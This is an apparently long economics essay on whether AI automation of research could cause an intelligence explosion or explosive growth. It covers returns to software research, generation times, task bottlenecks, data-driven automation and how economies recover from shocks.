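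In this model, the share of tasks done by humans shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. If AI took over every task, only the first condition would determine the outcome. Tadepalli also treats doing a task better as equivalent to doing more of it. This excludes an explosion driven by AI that chooses research directions better than any person could, a possibility some forecasters consider important.

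### Whether experiments need more hardware

AI systems that do research need hardware both to run and to test their ideas, for instance by training trial models. Tadepalli leaves this second use out of his model and says it could be one of the biggest obstacles to an explosion. If hardware is fixed and the number of AI researchers rises a hundredfold, each has a hundredth as much computing power for experiments.

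How much this slows research depends on how easily thinking can replace experimenting. Tadepalli reports two estimates by the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu. They find an elasticity of substitution between hardware and researchers of 2.58 when they count all the computing power that companies use for research. The estimate falls to −0.10, effectively zero, when they count only experiments at the scale of the largest models.

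Suppose hardware and researchers have equal weight in research, and the number of researchers rises a hundredfold while hardware for experiments stays fixed. Research output rises about 35-fold if the elasticity is 2.58, but doesn't rise at all if it is zero. The disagreement over the elasticity is largely about whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If they have to test each idea at full size, a fixed stock of hardware limits progress no matter how clever they are.

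An elasticity of one lies between these cases. According to figures Tadepalli takes from Anson Ho and Whitfill, computing makes up about two thirds of research spending. With an elasticity of one, AI labour would therefore have an exponent of only a third in research effort, and λ/β would have to exceed 3 instead of 1 for software to accelerate on fixed hardware. The threshold would return to 1 if better software reduced the computing needed for each experiment as quickly as it increased the supply of AI labour. More hardware would also ease the limit, but only as fast as factories could produce it.

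Even with plenty of hardware, research may be hard to divide among millions of workers. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* questions the assumption that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Additional researchers help only if there are enough separate problems to work on in parallel and someone can combine the results. In the idea production function, λ would then fall as the workforce grows. If useful research effort eventually stopped rising, the growth rate of technology would fall in proportion to A^−β, and the loop would no longer accelerate. The paper still considers a technological explosion probable after automation, so its argument mainly weakens forecasts that extrapolate from research teams of today's size.

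### The time needed for one round

Most of these equations treat improvement as continuous. In practice, a company develops a system, uses it to develop the next one, and repeats. Ord calls the length of each cycle the generation time and shows that it determines whether a singularity is possible.

Using the same integral test as Solow, he first shows that growth can accelerate without a singularity, for example if

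dA/dt = A·log A

Growth could be faster than exponential without reaching a singularity if each researcher's productivity rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of colleagues, for example because researchers learned a little from one another's work. In continuous models, this happens only under a narrow range of assumptions. In models where improvement comes in rounds, accelerating growth normally takes this form.

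For example, if A starts at 1 and follows dA/dt = A², it becomes infinite after one year. If improvement instead comes in yearly rounds that each add A², A is 2 after one year, 6 after two, 42 after three and more than three million after five. A stays finite at every date, because only a finite number of rounds have taken place by then. If the rounds come every three months and each adds A²/4, A is 3.7 after one year and about 3,200 after two.

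A singularity requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero quickly enough. In an example from Solomonoff, the first doubling of computer speed takes two years and each later doubling takes AI researchers half as long as the one before, so all the doublings together take four years. But if, compared with the first round, the second takes half as long, the third a third as long and the hundredth a hundredth as long, the total time grows without limit and there is no singularity, however much A improves in each round. If the rounds do shrink quickly enough, even small additions to A are sufficient, as long as their sum grows without limit.

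Ord thinks it highly unlikely that companies can make the generation time arbitrarily short. Developing a new generation of chipmaking machines takes decades, and improving the training of a large model takes months. An AI system can take only seconds to revise the program that manages its tools, but such revisions soon run out if nothing else improves. He therefore finds it plausible that AI progress would speed up until the generation time reached its minimum, then continue at a very fast but constant exponential rate, and finally level off.

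If rounds of research have a minimum length, the effect on growth might not be visible until late. Suppose each round improves software by 50%, the first takes six months and each is 10% shorter than the last. Without a minimum length, infinitely many rounds fit into five years. With a minimum of one month, progress is identical for the first 50 months, during which software improves almost a thousandfold. After 59 months, software has improved about five million-fold without the minimum and 38,000-fold with it. One month later, the improvement is infinite without the minimum, while with it software continues to improve about 130-fold a year.

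On this account, the singularity that Davidson and colleagues simulate is more likely to represent a period of very rapid growth than a date on which the growth rate becomes infinite. Progress could still be dramatic, since, as Ord points out, even a constant tenfold speed-up of AI research would produce a decade of progress each year.

Ord's argument also limits what companies can learn by monitoring their own progress. Jafari and colleagues propose measuring the exponent that relates the speed of improvement to capability, and using it to confirm safety or raise an alarm. Their mathematical results apply if the exponent stays above one or stays below one from then on, but measurements can show this only for the levels of capability reached so far. Ord concludes that an exponent above one is evidence for an explosion, but not proof, and he suggests that companies also report their generation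 times.

A further problem is that one measure of AI progress can become infinite while ability elsewhere remains modest. For example, if a system's average time between mistakes on one kind of task becomes infinite, it has stopped making mistakes on that task, but it may still be unable to do other kinds.

### Estimates of the returns to software research

Researchers estimate λ/β for software by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, concluded that software probably improves faster than research effort grows. In that case, the first AI systems that could fully automate AI development might produce dramatically better ones within months, even on fixed hardware. Tadepalli compares this with his own estimate and with three other works,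 by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, by Ho and Whitfill, and by Ege Erdil and colleagues:

| Source | Field | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Several fields | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
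| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

All the central estimates are well above the economy-wide 0.32, which supports treating AI research separately. But most of the ranges include 1, so it remains unclear whether a software explosion would occur.

Tadepalli's own estimate of the returns, 1.07, depends heavily on the choice of data. He divides an efficiency growth rate of 0.92 a year by a growth rate of 0.86 for research staff, whose numbers have grown about 2.3-fold a year at leading AI companies. (Both are continuous rates; 0.69 would mean a doubling every year.) Half the weight in the efficiency rate goes to the falling cost of running openly available models that reach a fixed score on a science test. Using this source alone raises the estimate to 1.36. Counting the growth of hardware for experiments as part of research effort lowers it to 0.80.

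The other half of the weight goes to three studies of training. One of them, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, finds much slower progress. They retrained older types of models with and without later innovations, and could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. But a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training. Only a factor of about 2.6, or 9% a year, was independent of scale. If that were the relevant rate, the returns would be about 0.1.

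With fixed hardware, the relevant rate probably lies between these extremes. Researchers could still discover methods that work especially well at today's scale, but they would lose the gains that existing methods bring when companies train larger models. The historical estimates come from years when both hardware and research staff grew quickly, so they may overstate what AI researchers could achieve with software alone.

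### Capability and the odds of an explosion

No one has a complete list of the tasks in AI research, so Tadepalli estimates capability indirectly. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to software and the rest to hardware. From the lengths of METR's tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI do 60% of the work that only people could do before.

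This gives capability returns of 3.45, well above the threshold of one. The estimate is less secure than it looks, because it depends on how much research consists of very long tasks. Tadepalli has to infer this from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. None took longer than 18.5 hours, whereas a research project can last months. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much real research lacks.

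Tadepalli combined the uncertainties by drawing 200,000 sets of values from plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges reflect the published evidence and the model leaves out experiments. The more useful result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

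### How strong the loop is now

*The economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors, also distinguishes capability from efficiency, but it focuses on directly measuring how strongly one part of the loop responds to another, without deriving these responses from a detailed model of research tasks. Tadepalli's method needs more assumptions but can make better use of historical data. Direct measurement would be especially valuable now that AI does part of the research, because most historical estimates describe research by people.

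AI companies' own reports show that AI has become an important research tool. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic says that its Claude models wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had an automated research intern that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the research priorities. Neither report measures λ/β. Code is only one input to research, so a company can automate most of its coding without speeding up its discoveries by as much.

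Anthropic has also published a measure closer to Tadepalli's concept of capability. It divided its AI research into 378 categories, weighted them by working time and used its own models to rate how far AI had automated each. According to the company, Claude led less than 1% of this work in February 2026 and 26% in August, under human supervision. Anthropic published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check the ratings task by task.

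If 26% were the share of tasks that AI could do without people, then by Tadepalli's formula even unlimited AI labour could make research only about 2.2 times as productive. The share of work led by people would have fallen from over 99% to 74% in six months, a rate of about 0.6 a year, compared with the roughly 2.5 implied by Tadepalli's calibration. Putting the slower rate into his formula lowers the capability returns from 3.45 to about 0.8, which is too low for an explosion.

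This comparison is crude because a company may take time to hand over work that its AI can already do, and two observations cannot show whether the change is speeding up. But it casts doubt on the conclusion that capability is already improving fast enough. Data on time horizons measure what AI can do on short, well-defined tasks, and a research organisation may take much longer to use that ability to do research with fewer people.

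## Tasks that AI cannot do: how bottlenecks slow or stop a takeoff

In Tadepalli's model, a research organisation gains little from more AI labour while people still have to do half its tasks. The same can happen to a whole economy. Aghion, Jones and Jones model output as a combination of many tasks, which machines gradually take over from people. If the tasks are gross complements, an economy whose machines do most of them almost for free can still grow slowly, because the remaining tasks limit its output.

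### An economy with half its tasks automated

Suppose all tasks have equal weight and the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is 0.5. Machines do half of the tasks and produce an amount M of each. People do the other half and produce an amount H of each. Total output is then

Y = 1/(0.5/M + 0.5/H)

M, H and output all start at 1. In the table, machines improve while people keep producing the same amount. The last column gives output for an elasticity of one, where Y = √(M·H).

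| Output of each automated task | Total output, σ = 0.5 | Share of spending on automated tasks, σ = 0.5 | Total output, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 33% | 1.4 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 9% | 3.2 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1% | 10 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 0% | Unlimited |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited output of the automated tasks only doubles total output. Their price falls faster than their quantity rises, so buyers spend less on them while using far more. With an elasticity of one, the fall in price exactly offsets the rise in quantity, so the automated tasks keep half of all spending, and total output has no ceiling.

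These shares also determine how fast the economy grows, because output growth is the average of the tasks' growth rates, weighted by spending. If machines improve by 20% a year and people by 1%, output grows by 10.5% at first. Growth falls to 2.7% once machines produce ten times as much as they did at the start, and to 1.2% once they produce a hundred times as much. It gradually approaches the growth rate of the slowest tasks, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease.

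The twofold limit assumes that nobody changes jobs. If the workers replaced by machines move to the other half of the tasks, H doubles too, and output can rise fourfold. Erdil and Besiroglu used this formula for their hundredfold gain. Estimates of the gain from the same automation can therefore differ widely depending on what happens to the workers it replaces.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use the version without job changes to study AI. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by 2% with an elasticity of 0.5, and by 0.9% with their preferred value of 0.3. They assign a third of output to work that people can do at a computer. Making all of that work free and unlimited would raise output by less than a fifth, or by almost four fifths if the workers and equipment this freed could do the remaining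 tasks equally well.

### Automation at a steady pace

Economies do not stop after automating half of their tasks. Suppose that every year machines take over a fraction x of the tasks that people still do. Workers then concentrate on fewer tasks, and fewer tasks hold back the rest. The two effects together raise the efficiency of labour by

x/(1 − σ)

per year. In the long run output per worker grows at this rate too, if nothing else improves and people invest enough to equip the newly automated tasks.

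| Remaining human tasks automated per year | Growth, σ = 0.3 | Growth, σ = 0.5 | Growth, σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 2.4% | 3.4% | 5.7% |
| 4.2% | 6% | 8.4% | 14% |
| 10% | 14% | 20% | 33% |
| 20% | 29% | 40% | 67% |

Automating a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year produces constant growth, which could explain why growth in the leading economies has not accelerated despite more than a century of automation. Growth keeps rising only if that fraction increases every year, and whether AI causes a takeoff depends on how fast it increases.

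### How much automation contributed to past growth

Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti estimated this fraction for the United States. In their model, a firm gives a task to machines as soon as they cost no more than workers. The two cost the same at that point, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes later, because the machines keep improving much faster than people.

They estimate that machines took over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks per year between 1950 and 2023. With an elasticity of 0.3, this alone should have raised the efficiency of labour by 2.4% a year. It actually rose by 2.3%. That leaves −0.1% a year for everything else, including any improvement in how well people do a given task. Total factor productivity, the part of output that additional capital and labour do not explain, grew by 1.2% a year. Machines receive about 35% of income, so their productivity must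 have grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than that of people:

1.2% ≈ −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%

This is a minimum because Jones and Tonetti assume that the next tasks to be automated use at least as much labour as the average remaining task. They defend the assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks hard for people, such as calculation, tend to be easy for machines.

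They then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no more tasks. The machines' work would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell to almost nothing, whereas it actually rose to 42%. Most productivity growth would have disappeared. The table gives this loss and the other main estimates by sector, starting in 1950 for private business and agriculture and in 1987 for the rest.

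| Sector | Human tasks automated per year | Lead of machines in yearly productivity growth (at least) | Productivity growth lost without further automation (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1.7% | 3.6 points | 87% |
| Agriculture | 2.0% | 3.2 points | 28% |
| Computers | 4.2% | 9.5 points | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 2.4% | 5.5 points | 57% |
| Retail | 1.6% | 8.5 points | 50% |
| Software | 3.2% | 3.8 points | 50% |

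The share of past growth that automation explains depends on what one counts as automation's contribution. It is zero if one counts only the moment a task switches from people to machines, and 87% if one counts all later improvements in the machines. *Past Automation and Future AI*, a February 2026 seminar summary from Markus' Academy, puts the share at around half.

The weakest part of the estimate is the rate of automation. Jones and Tonetti obtained it by asking ChatGPT to list essential tasks in each sector and judge how far machines had taken over each one in different decades. By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If the true rate were half as high, the minimum lead of machines would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the data would no longer show that machines improve much faster than people.

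The elasticity has better support. A survey they cite puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3 on average, and two recent papers put it between 0.4 and 0.7. The elasticity between tasks should be lower, because capital can also replace labour by taking over whole tasks. They add that computers earned 4.3% of income in the late 1990s but only 3% recently, even though computing power had grown enormously. Prices fell by more than enough to offset the growth in quantity, as they should when the elasticity is below one.

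A higher elasticity would also be hard to reconcile with ChatGPT's estimate of the rate of automation. At an elasticity of 0.5, everything other than automation would have contributed −0.9% a year to growth. That would mean people had become steadily worse at their work, or something else had reduced productivity, for seventy years. Either the elasticity is low or ChatGPT overestimated how fast machines took over.

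### Why growth accelerates slowly in their forecast

To forecast the effects of AI, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. The economy spends a constant share of output on research, and the resulting ideas improve machines a lot and people a little. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. Ideas get harder to find at nearly the rate that Bloom and colleagues estimated, with β = 3 and λ = 1.

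In one scenario, private business continues its historical pattern. Doubling research spending eventually yields 26% more ideas, makes machines 2.6 times as productive and, once the capital stock has adjusted, raises output to 1.93 times its original level. This is just short of the doubling in output needed to double research spending again, so the feedback would fade without population growth, which the model sets at 1% a year.

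Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the feedback by Φ, the percentage by which output eventually rises when research spending rises by 1%. Here Φ is 0.95. If Φ is below one and the population grows at rate n, income per person eventually grows at

Φ·n/(1 − Φ)

or 19% a year in this scenario. But the economy approaches that rate extremely slowly. With β at 3, research spending has to grow more than three times as fast as ideas before ideas can accelerate. At the start of the simulation, ideas grow by 1% a year and output, and with it research spending, by 3%, so ideas only keep their pace. Income per person grows by 2% a year at first and by 2.5% in 2075. In 2060, it is 13% higher than it would have been at constant growth.

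Part of this small acceleration may have little to do with AI. The model starts with a drag on growth of 0.6 percentage points a year from unspecified causes, which gradually disappears. Removing it completely would add slightly more to growth than the whole increase predicted by 2075.

The other scenario assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as in the computer industry. Φ is then about 2, so doubling research spending eventually quadruples output. Growth in income per person starts at 4.2%, exceeds 6% after ten years and approaches 10% after twenty. Income becomes infinite within about forty years, unless some tasks always need people. Jones and Tonetti start the simulation in 2020, so they date this to around 2060. But American income per person was not growing by 4% a year at the start of the 2020s, so the forty years are better counted from when machines everywhere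 begin to improve at the computer industry's pace.

The figures have changed between drafts. Jones and Tonetti wrote in January 2026 that output would be 4% above the path without acceleration by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060. The March version, used here, lowers the 2060 figure to 13%. Jones's slides from May, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), show gains of 4%, 15% and 38% along the same path, up from 3%, 13% and 35% in March.

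The long-run forecast is much less stable. In January, the historical scenario had a Φ above one, so growth accelerated without limit. In March, growth in that scenario settled at 19%. A Φ of 0.9 would give 9% growth, and 0.98 would give 49%. The data are too imprecise to show which of these outcomes is right, but the forecast for the next few decades is nearly the same for all of them.

### If some tasks always need people

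Jones and Tonetti also vary whether machines ever do the last few tasks. Growth explodes if machines eventually do everything, but if 3% of tasks always need people, it eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at their work. In the historical scenario, the two paths look the same for 75 years, so no one could tell from the next few decades of data which path the economy was on.

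A permanent bottleneck limits how far output can rise, but the limit can be high. By their estimates, people still do 19% of tasks and receive 58% of income. Suppose machines become unlimited at every task except a small remainder, and all workers move to that remainder. Output per worker then rises to these multiples of its present level:

| Tasks that always need people | Output per worker, σ = 0.3 | Output per worker, σ = 0.5 | Years of 30% growth needed to get there, σ = 0.3 |
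|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.2 times | 6.2 times | 4 |
| 5% | 8.5 times | 25 times | 8 |
| 1% | 85 times | 620 times | 17 |

Even an economy that always needs people for 5% of its tasks could grow explosively for eight years if machines took over the rest that quickly. This would raise the level of output but not its long-run growth rate, and growth would fall sharply afterwards. Bottlenecks prevent explosive growth altogether only if automation is slow or leaves a larger part of the work to people.

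### How fast automation would have to be

Davidson and colleagues give a similar reply to the argument from bottlenecks. They argue that even with an elasticity below one, growth can explode if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough.

The model above gives an idea of how quickly that would have to be. Suppose that whenever technology advances by 1%, people become e% better at their tasks and machines take over μ% of the tasks that people still do. If research receives a constant share of output, growth accelerates without limit when

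e + μ/(1 − σ) > β/λ

The left side is the percentage by which output per worker rises, and the right side is the percentage by which research spending has to rise to keep technology growing at the same rate. Apart from the term e, this is Tadepalli's capability condition. To satisfy it, machines must keep taking over at least μ% of the remaining tasks with each further advance, so a single wave of automation is not enough, however fast it is.

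With Jones and Tonetti's values (e = 0.5, σ = 0.3 and β/λ = 3), μ has to exceed 1.75. They assume that technology advances by 1% a year, so their historical rate of automation implies a μ of 1.7, just below the threshold. The computer industry's μ is 4.2, far above it. The threshold is lower if research on AI has much better returns than other research. With β/λ = 1, for example, μ would only have to exceed 0.35.

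Passing the threshold does not make growth fast. For growth to reach 30% a year with an elasticity of 0.3, machines would have to take over about 20% of the remaining human tasks every year, roughly twelve times the historical rate.

There is little evidence that this is happening across the economy. In Jones and Tonetti's data, the rate for private business has been around 2% a year since 1950 and has slowed slightly since 2000, though in software it has risen substantially. Taken at face value, Anthropic's figures for its own AI research would correspond to about 60% a year. But they cover six months at one company, and a fast start is weak evidence about the last tasks, which may be the hardest. Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which have taken more than twenty years since an American robot-car competition in 2005.

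Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement about AI and growth to how seriously each side takes such bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts the task model but expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. Even the fast scenario in the draft he cites of Jones and Tonetti's paper reaches only 13% by that year. He attributes nearly all of the difference to when robots will be able to do general work as well as a typical person. He expects this around 2030, and reads the slow scenario as putting it in the 2040s or later. He also objects that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show what happens when one AI system can learn many different tasks.

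This is a fair criticism of extrapolating the historical rate. If machines could do all the physical and mental work needed to produce more machines, human labour would no longer be the bottleneck, and estimates of how people limited production in the past would be little use for predicting the future. The 2030 date has much weaker support. Bayesian Investor derives it mainly from AI's rapid progress on mental tasks and promising experiments with robot hands, and simply claims that the trend carries over to physical work. He expects energy and similar inputs to become the new bottlenecks, so the elasticity would still matter, but for different tasks.

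He makes the stronger point that an economy can build power stations and robots without some of the tasks that Jones and Tonetti say people will probably do for decades, such as comforting a dementia patient at night, teaching kindergarten and playing professional sport. These tasks could hold back household consumption while the stock of machines grew very fast, much as in Trammell and Korinek's case of automated machine-building.

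### Machines that learn from doing the work

Another model supports the view that bottlenecks are eventually overcome. In *Data-Driven Automation* by Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), doing a task produces data that help machines do it better. A machine's productivity at a task is proportional to D^η, where D is the amount of data and η lies between zero and one, so each additional piece of data helps less than the one before.

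With a fixed stock of machines, automation is fast at first and then very slow. If tasks are gross complements, the share that people do eventually falls in proportion to

t^(−η/(1−η))

where t is time. In a numerical example with η = 0.2, the exponent is −1/4, so halving the human share takes another fifteen times as long as the process has already lasted. Machines could do the remaining tasks, but computing power is scarce and more valuable elsewhere. Learning in one sector can even delay automation in the others. If software companies learn a great deal from their own data, they attract capital that other industries would otherwise use to automate.

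If the economy can build more machines, however, Farboodi and colleagues prove that output becomes infinite at a finite date, even if tasks are strong complements, additional data help very little and machines wear out quickly. In a simplified version, once machines do nearly everything, output is proportional to D^η·K, where D is data and K is capital. Both come from production, so both can double. With η at 0.2, doubling both raises output 2.3-fold. This is Solow's example of slightly increasing returns, with η in place of h, and it leads to a singularity for any positive η.

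The model assumes that capital and labour are perfect substitutes within each task, and that with enough data machines become good enough at every task for firms to use them. It does not require capital and labour to be gross substitutes in the economy as a whole, so today's low estimates of the economy-wide elasticity of substitution do not refute it. Jones and Tonetti also treat machines and people as perfect substitutes within a task, but they allow for tasks at which machines never become productive. The model's singularity depends on ruling out such tasks. The proof does not establish whether the singularity would take decades or millennia.

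### Whether anyone would buy the output

In his Foundation for American Innovation essay, Hammond argues that demand is another bottleneck, because people have to consume what an economy produces. If everybody already has enough, there is no reason to produce ten times as much.

Total output can grow quickly even when household consumption grows slowly, because output also includes new factories, power stations, computers and research. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which households consume 75 and the other 25 goes to investment and research. If consumption grows by 3% a year and the rest doubles every year, total output reaches 282 after three years. That is average growth of 41% a year, although households consume only 9% more than at the start.

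Hammond could reply that nobody would keep building factories unless somebody eventually wanted their products. This version of the objection is about how quickly people tire of additional consumption, which η measures in the standard model of saving introduced earlier (a different η from the one for data). With the return and impatience assumed there, raising η from 2 to 14 lowers the consumption growth people choose from 14% a year to 2%. So demand can stop a takeoff if η rises fast enough as people get richer, even though investment counts as output.

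By Binder's figures, ordinary demand could absorb a tenfold rise in physical output. Demand could therefore plausibly limit growth in the long run, but it is a weak reason to expect growth to stay in single digits during the first decade or two after automation.

People's tastes could also create bottlenecks that technology cannot remove. Jones suggests that people may choose to value experiences involving other people, such as art, music and sport. If audiences insist on human musicians, concerts remain a human task even when machines play equally well. As other products get cheaper, people would spend more of their income on concerts, and consumption would grow only as fast as the supply of such experiences.

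### Measured output and welfare

Statisticians calculate economic growth roughly as in the example of the half-automated economy, weighting the growth of each product by its share of spending. When automated products receive 1% of spending, 20% growth in their quantity adds only 0.2 percentage points to output growth. This small contribution may be accurate. If people already have as many cheap products as they can use, extra products add little to their welfare, so the same bottleneck limits both welfare and measured output.

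But people may depend heavily on a product that accounts for a small share of spending. In the example, output would fall to zero without the automated tasks, even when they account for only 1% of spending. Computers' 3% share of income likewise reflects what slightly more computing is worth, so it is a poor measure of what people would lose if all computers stopped working.

Measured output and welfare can also diverge. In the economy that tripled its output in three years, household consumption rose only 9%. By contrast, a cheap cure for a common disease could reduce hospital spending, and with it measured output, while patients lived longer. Jones values avoiding a 1% risk of death at $100,000, which is more than a year's output per person in the United States. If AI research extended lives but people still did most other work, welfare could rise much faster than output.

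Bottlenecks do not protect an economy against losses. In the half-automated economy, increasing the output of the automated tasks tenfold raises total output by 82%, while cutting their output to a tenth lowers total output by 82%. Jones therefore warns that weak links may delay AI's benefits while bringing its dangers forward, since someone using a capable AI system to hack the financial system would need to damage only one link.

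## Whether temporary shocks still fade

If a war or a cyberattack destroys part of a country's capital, Solow's model predicts that the country will eventually return to its old growth path. The remaining machines become scarcer and more valuable, so people invest more until they have made up the loss. Romer (1986), in *Increasing Returns and Long-Run Growth*, summarised this result as "current disturbances have no long-run effect" on output and consumption. He described it to introduce a model in which it fails. Hammond relies on the result when he cites rapid recoveries as evidence against explosive growth.

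### What brings a Solow economy back

In Solow's model, losses of capital fade because the paths of labour and technology do not depend on output. If a war destroys a tenth of the machines, the workforce and its efficiency keep growing as before. Each remaining machine has more workers and produces more, so investment rises relative to depreciation, and the capital stock returns to the path determined by labour and technology. This happens even though capital, labour and technology all grow without bound. At 3% a year, the capital stock grows 19-fold in a century.

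Even in Solow's model, only losses of capital fade, while losses of labour or technology have permanent effects. If an epidemic kills a tenth of the workers and the population then grows at its usual rate, the workforce stays 10% smaller than it would have been, and total output is also 10% smaller in the long run. Output per worker rises for a while, because the survivors have more machines each, and then returns to its old path. A country that lost a tenth of its technology would be 10% poorer per worker forever, just as the one-time gain of 20% from AI tools in the earlier example was permanent.

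### The same loss in three economies

Suppose three economies each lose a tenth of everything they can accumulate. The first is the Solow economy from before, which grows by 3% a year and has an exponent of a third on capital. The second has constant returns. It produces a dollar of output a year for every three dollars of capital and invests a quarter of it, so it grows by 8.3% a year. The third starts with the same saving rate and capital-output ratio as the second, but it has increasing returns, with output proportional to K^1.25. The second and third have no depreciation. The table shows how far each capital stock is below the level it would have reached without the loss.

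| Years after the loss | Diminishing returns | Constant returns | Increasing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 6% | 10% | 12% |
| 20 | 3.5% | 10% | 16% |
| 30 | 2% | 10% | 24% |
| 40 | 1.2% | 10% | 45% |
| 47 | 0.8% | 10% | 96% |

The last column shows that by year 47, the undamaged economy has 27 times as much capital as the damaged one. But the loss only delays the singularity from year 48 to about year 49.3, according to the date formula Solow gave in 1994.

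With constant or increasing returns, growth in these examples depends only on how much the economy has already accumulated, so after the loss the economy repeats its earlier growth. Rebuilding the lost tenth takes about 1.3 years in both cases, and the economy stays 1.3 years behind permanently. With constant returns, this delay keeps the capital stock 10% smaller than it would have been. With increasing returns, the gap widens beyond 10% because the undamaged economy grows faster and faster, and so gains more in 1.3 years.

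The Solow economy does not stay behind, because its workforce and technology keep advancing while it rebuilds.

The later a shock hits an accelerating economy, the less it delays the singularity. If the same loss happens after 31 years, when output is growing by 30% a year, the delay is only about five months. Gains also have little effect on the date. Starting with 10% more capital would bring the singularity forward by 1.1 years. In such an economy, shocks make a very large difference to output on a particular date but hardly change when takeoff occurs.

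### How people's saving changes the result

These examples assume that people always invest the same share of output. In Romer's 1986 model, people choose how much to invest. Firms invest in knowledge, some of which leaks to other firms, and production has increasing returns to knowledge. Romer assumed a limit to how fast research can expand knowledge, so growth speeds up towards a ceiling and never reaches a singularity.

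He considered what happens if firms learn that the stock of knowledge will receive a one-time boost. In one of his examples, the price of knowledge rises as soon as the news arrives, and firms invest more in knowledge before the boost occurs. Their response adds to the gain, and the difference it makes grows over time. In the standard model, investors instead offset changes in the capital stock.

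This amplification requires people to care little about keeping consumption even over time, which means η must be close to zero in the standard saving model introduced earlier. Romer notes that the effect would not appear with η above one, and the earlier example used a value of 2. Increasing returns therefore do not guarantee that investors will magnify every disturbance. But even when investors do not magnify a loss, they may not fully repair it. With a constant saving rate, the gap in the table widens although nobody changes their behaviour.

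### Ideas that people can rediscover

In semi-endogenous models, technology recovers from a temporary loss, but slowly. Jones (1995) proposed such a model in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* after finding that growth in industrial countries had not risen with the scale of their research, contrary to the predictions of earlier models. Technology in his model comes from research, but its long-run growth rate depends on factors economists usually take as given, such as population growth.

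Suppose an economy of this kind loses a tenth of its technology, while the number of researchers keeps growing as before. Researchers can then rediscover the lost ideas, which are easier to find than new ones. With β at 3.1, the estimate from Bloom and colleagues, technology initially grows 39% faster than before the loss. The speed of recovery depends on how fast research effort grows. If effort grows by 5.3% a year, as it has in the United States, half the loss is recovered after about 12 years. If effort grows only as fast as the population, at 1% a year, that takes about 64 years.

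Recovery is slower if research depends on money as well as people, because a poorer economy then does less research. When the economy spends a constant share of output on research, the condition for accelerating growth also determines whether losses from a temporary shock fade. They eventually fade if a + λ/β is below one, persist if it equals one, and grow if it exceeds one. With human workers the sum is about 0.65, so today's economies recover in the model, even though AI labour produces a takeoff in it.

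### Shocks that change the destination

Temporary shocks can have permanent effects even without accelerating growth. Figure II of Solow's 1956 article gives an example, an economy with two stable steady states, one with little capital per worker and one with a lot. Between them is an unstable steady state, and an economy slightly below it moves towards the poorer stable state, while one slightly above it grows towards the richer.

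In the earlier Solow economy, capital per effective worker settles at 8 and output per effective worker at 2. Suppose modern equipment makes output 2.25 times as large for a given amount of capital, but firms can use it only if the economy has at least 12 units of capital per effective worker. The economy then has a second steady state, with capital at 27 and output at 6.75.

If a war destroys half the capital of the richer economy, 13.5 units remain. Firms can still use modern equipment, and the economy recovers completely. If the war destroys 60%, only 10.8 units remain. Firms have to return to older methods, investment no longer covers upkeep, and capital keeps falling until it reaches 8. Output ends up permanently 70% lower. A one-time gift of 5 units would lift the poorer economy past the threshold and eventually more than triple its output. Growth returns to 3% in every case, so any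 lasting effect is on the level of output.

Such a trap exists only if the economy cannot modernise piece by piece. If it could give modern equipment to some workers and leave the rest with older methods, the economy with 8 units would gradually work its way up. A country might be unable to modernise this way if modern production needs a power grid or a railway network that is worth building only if it serves everyone.

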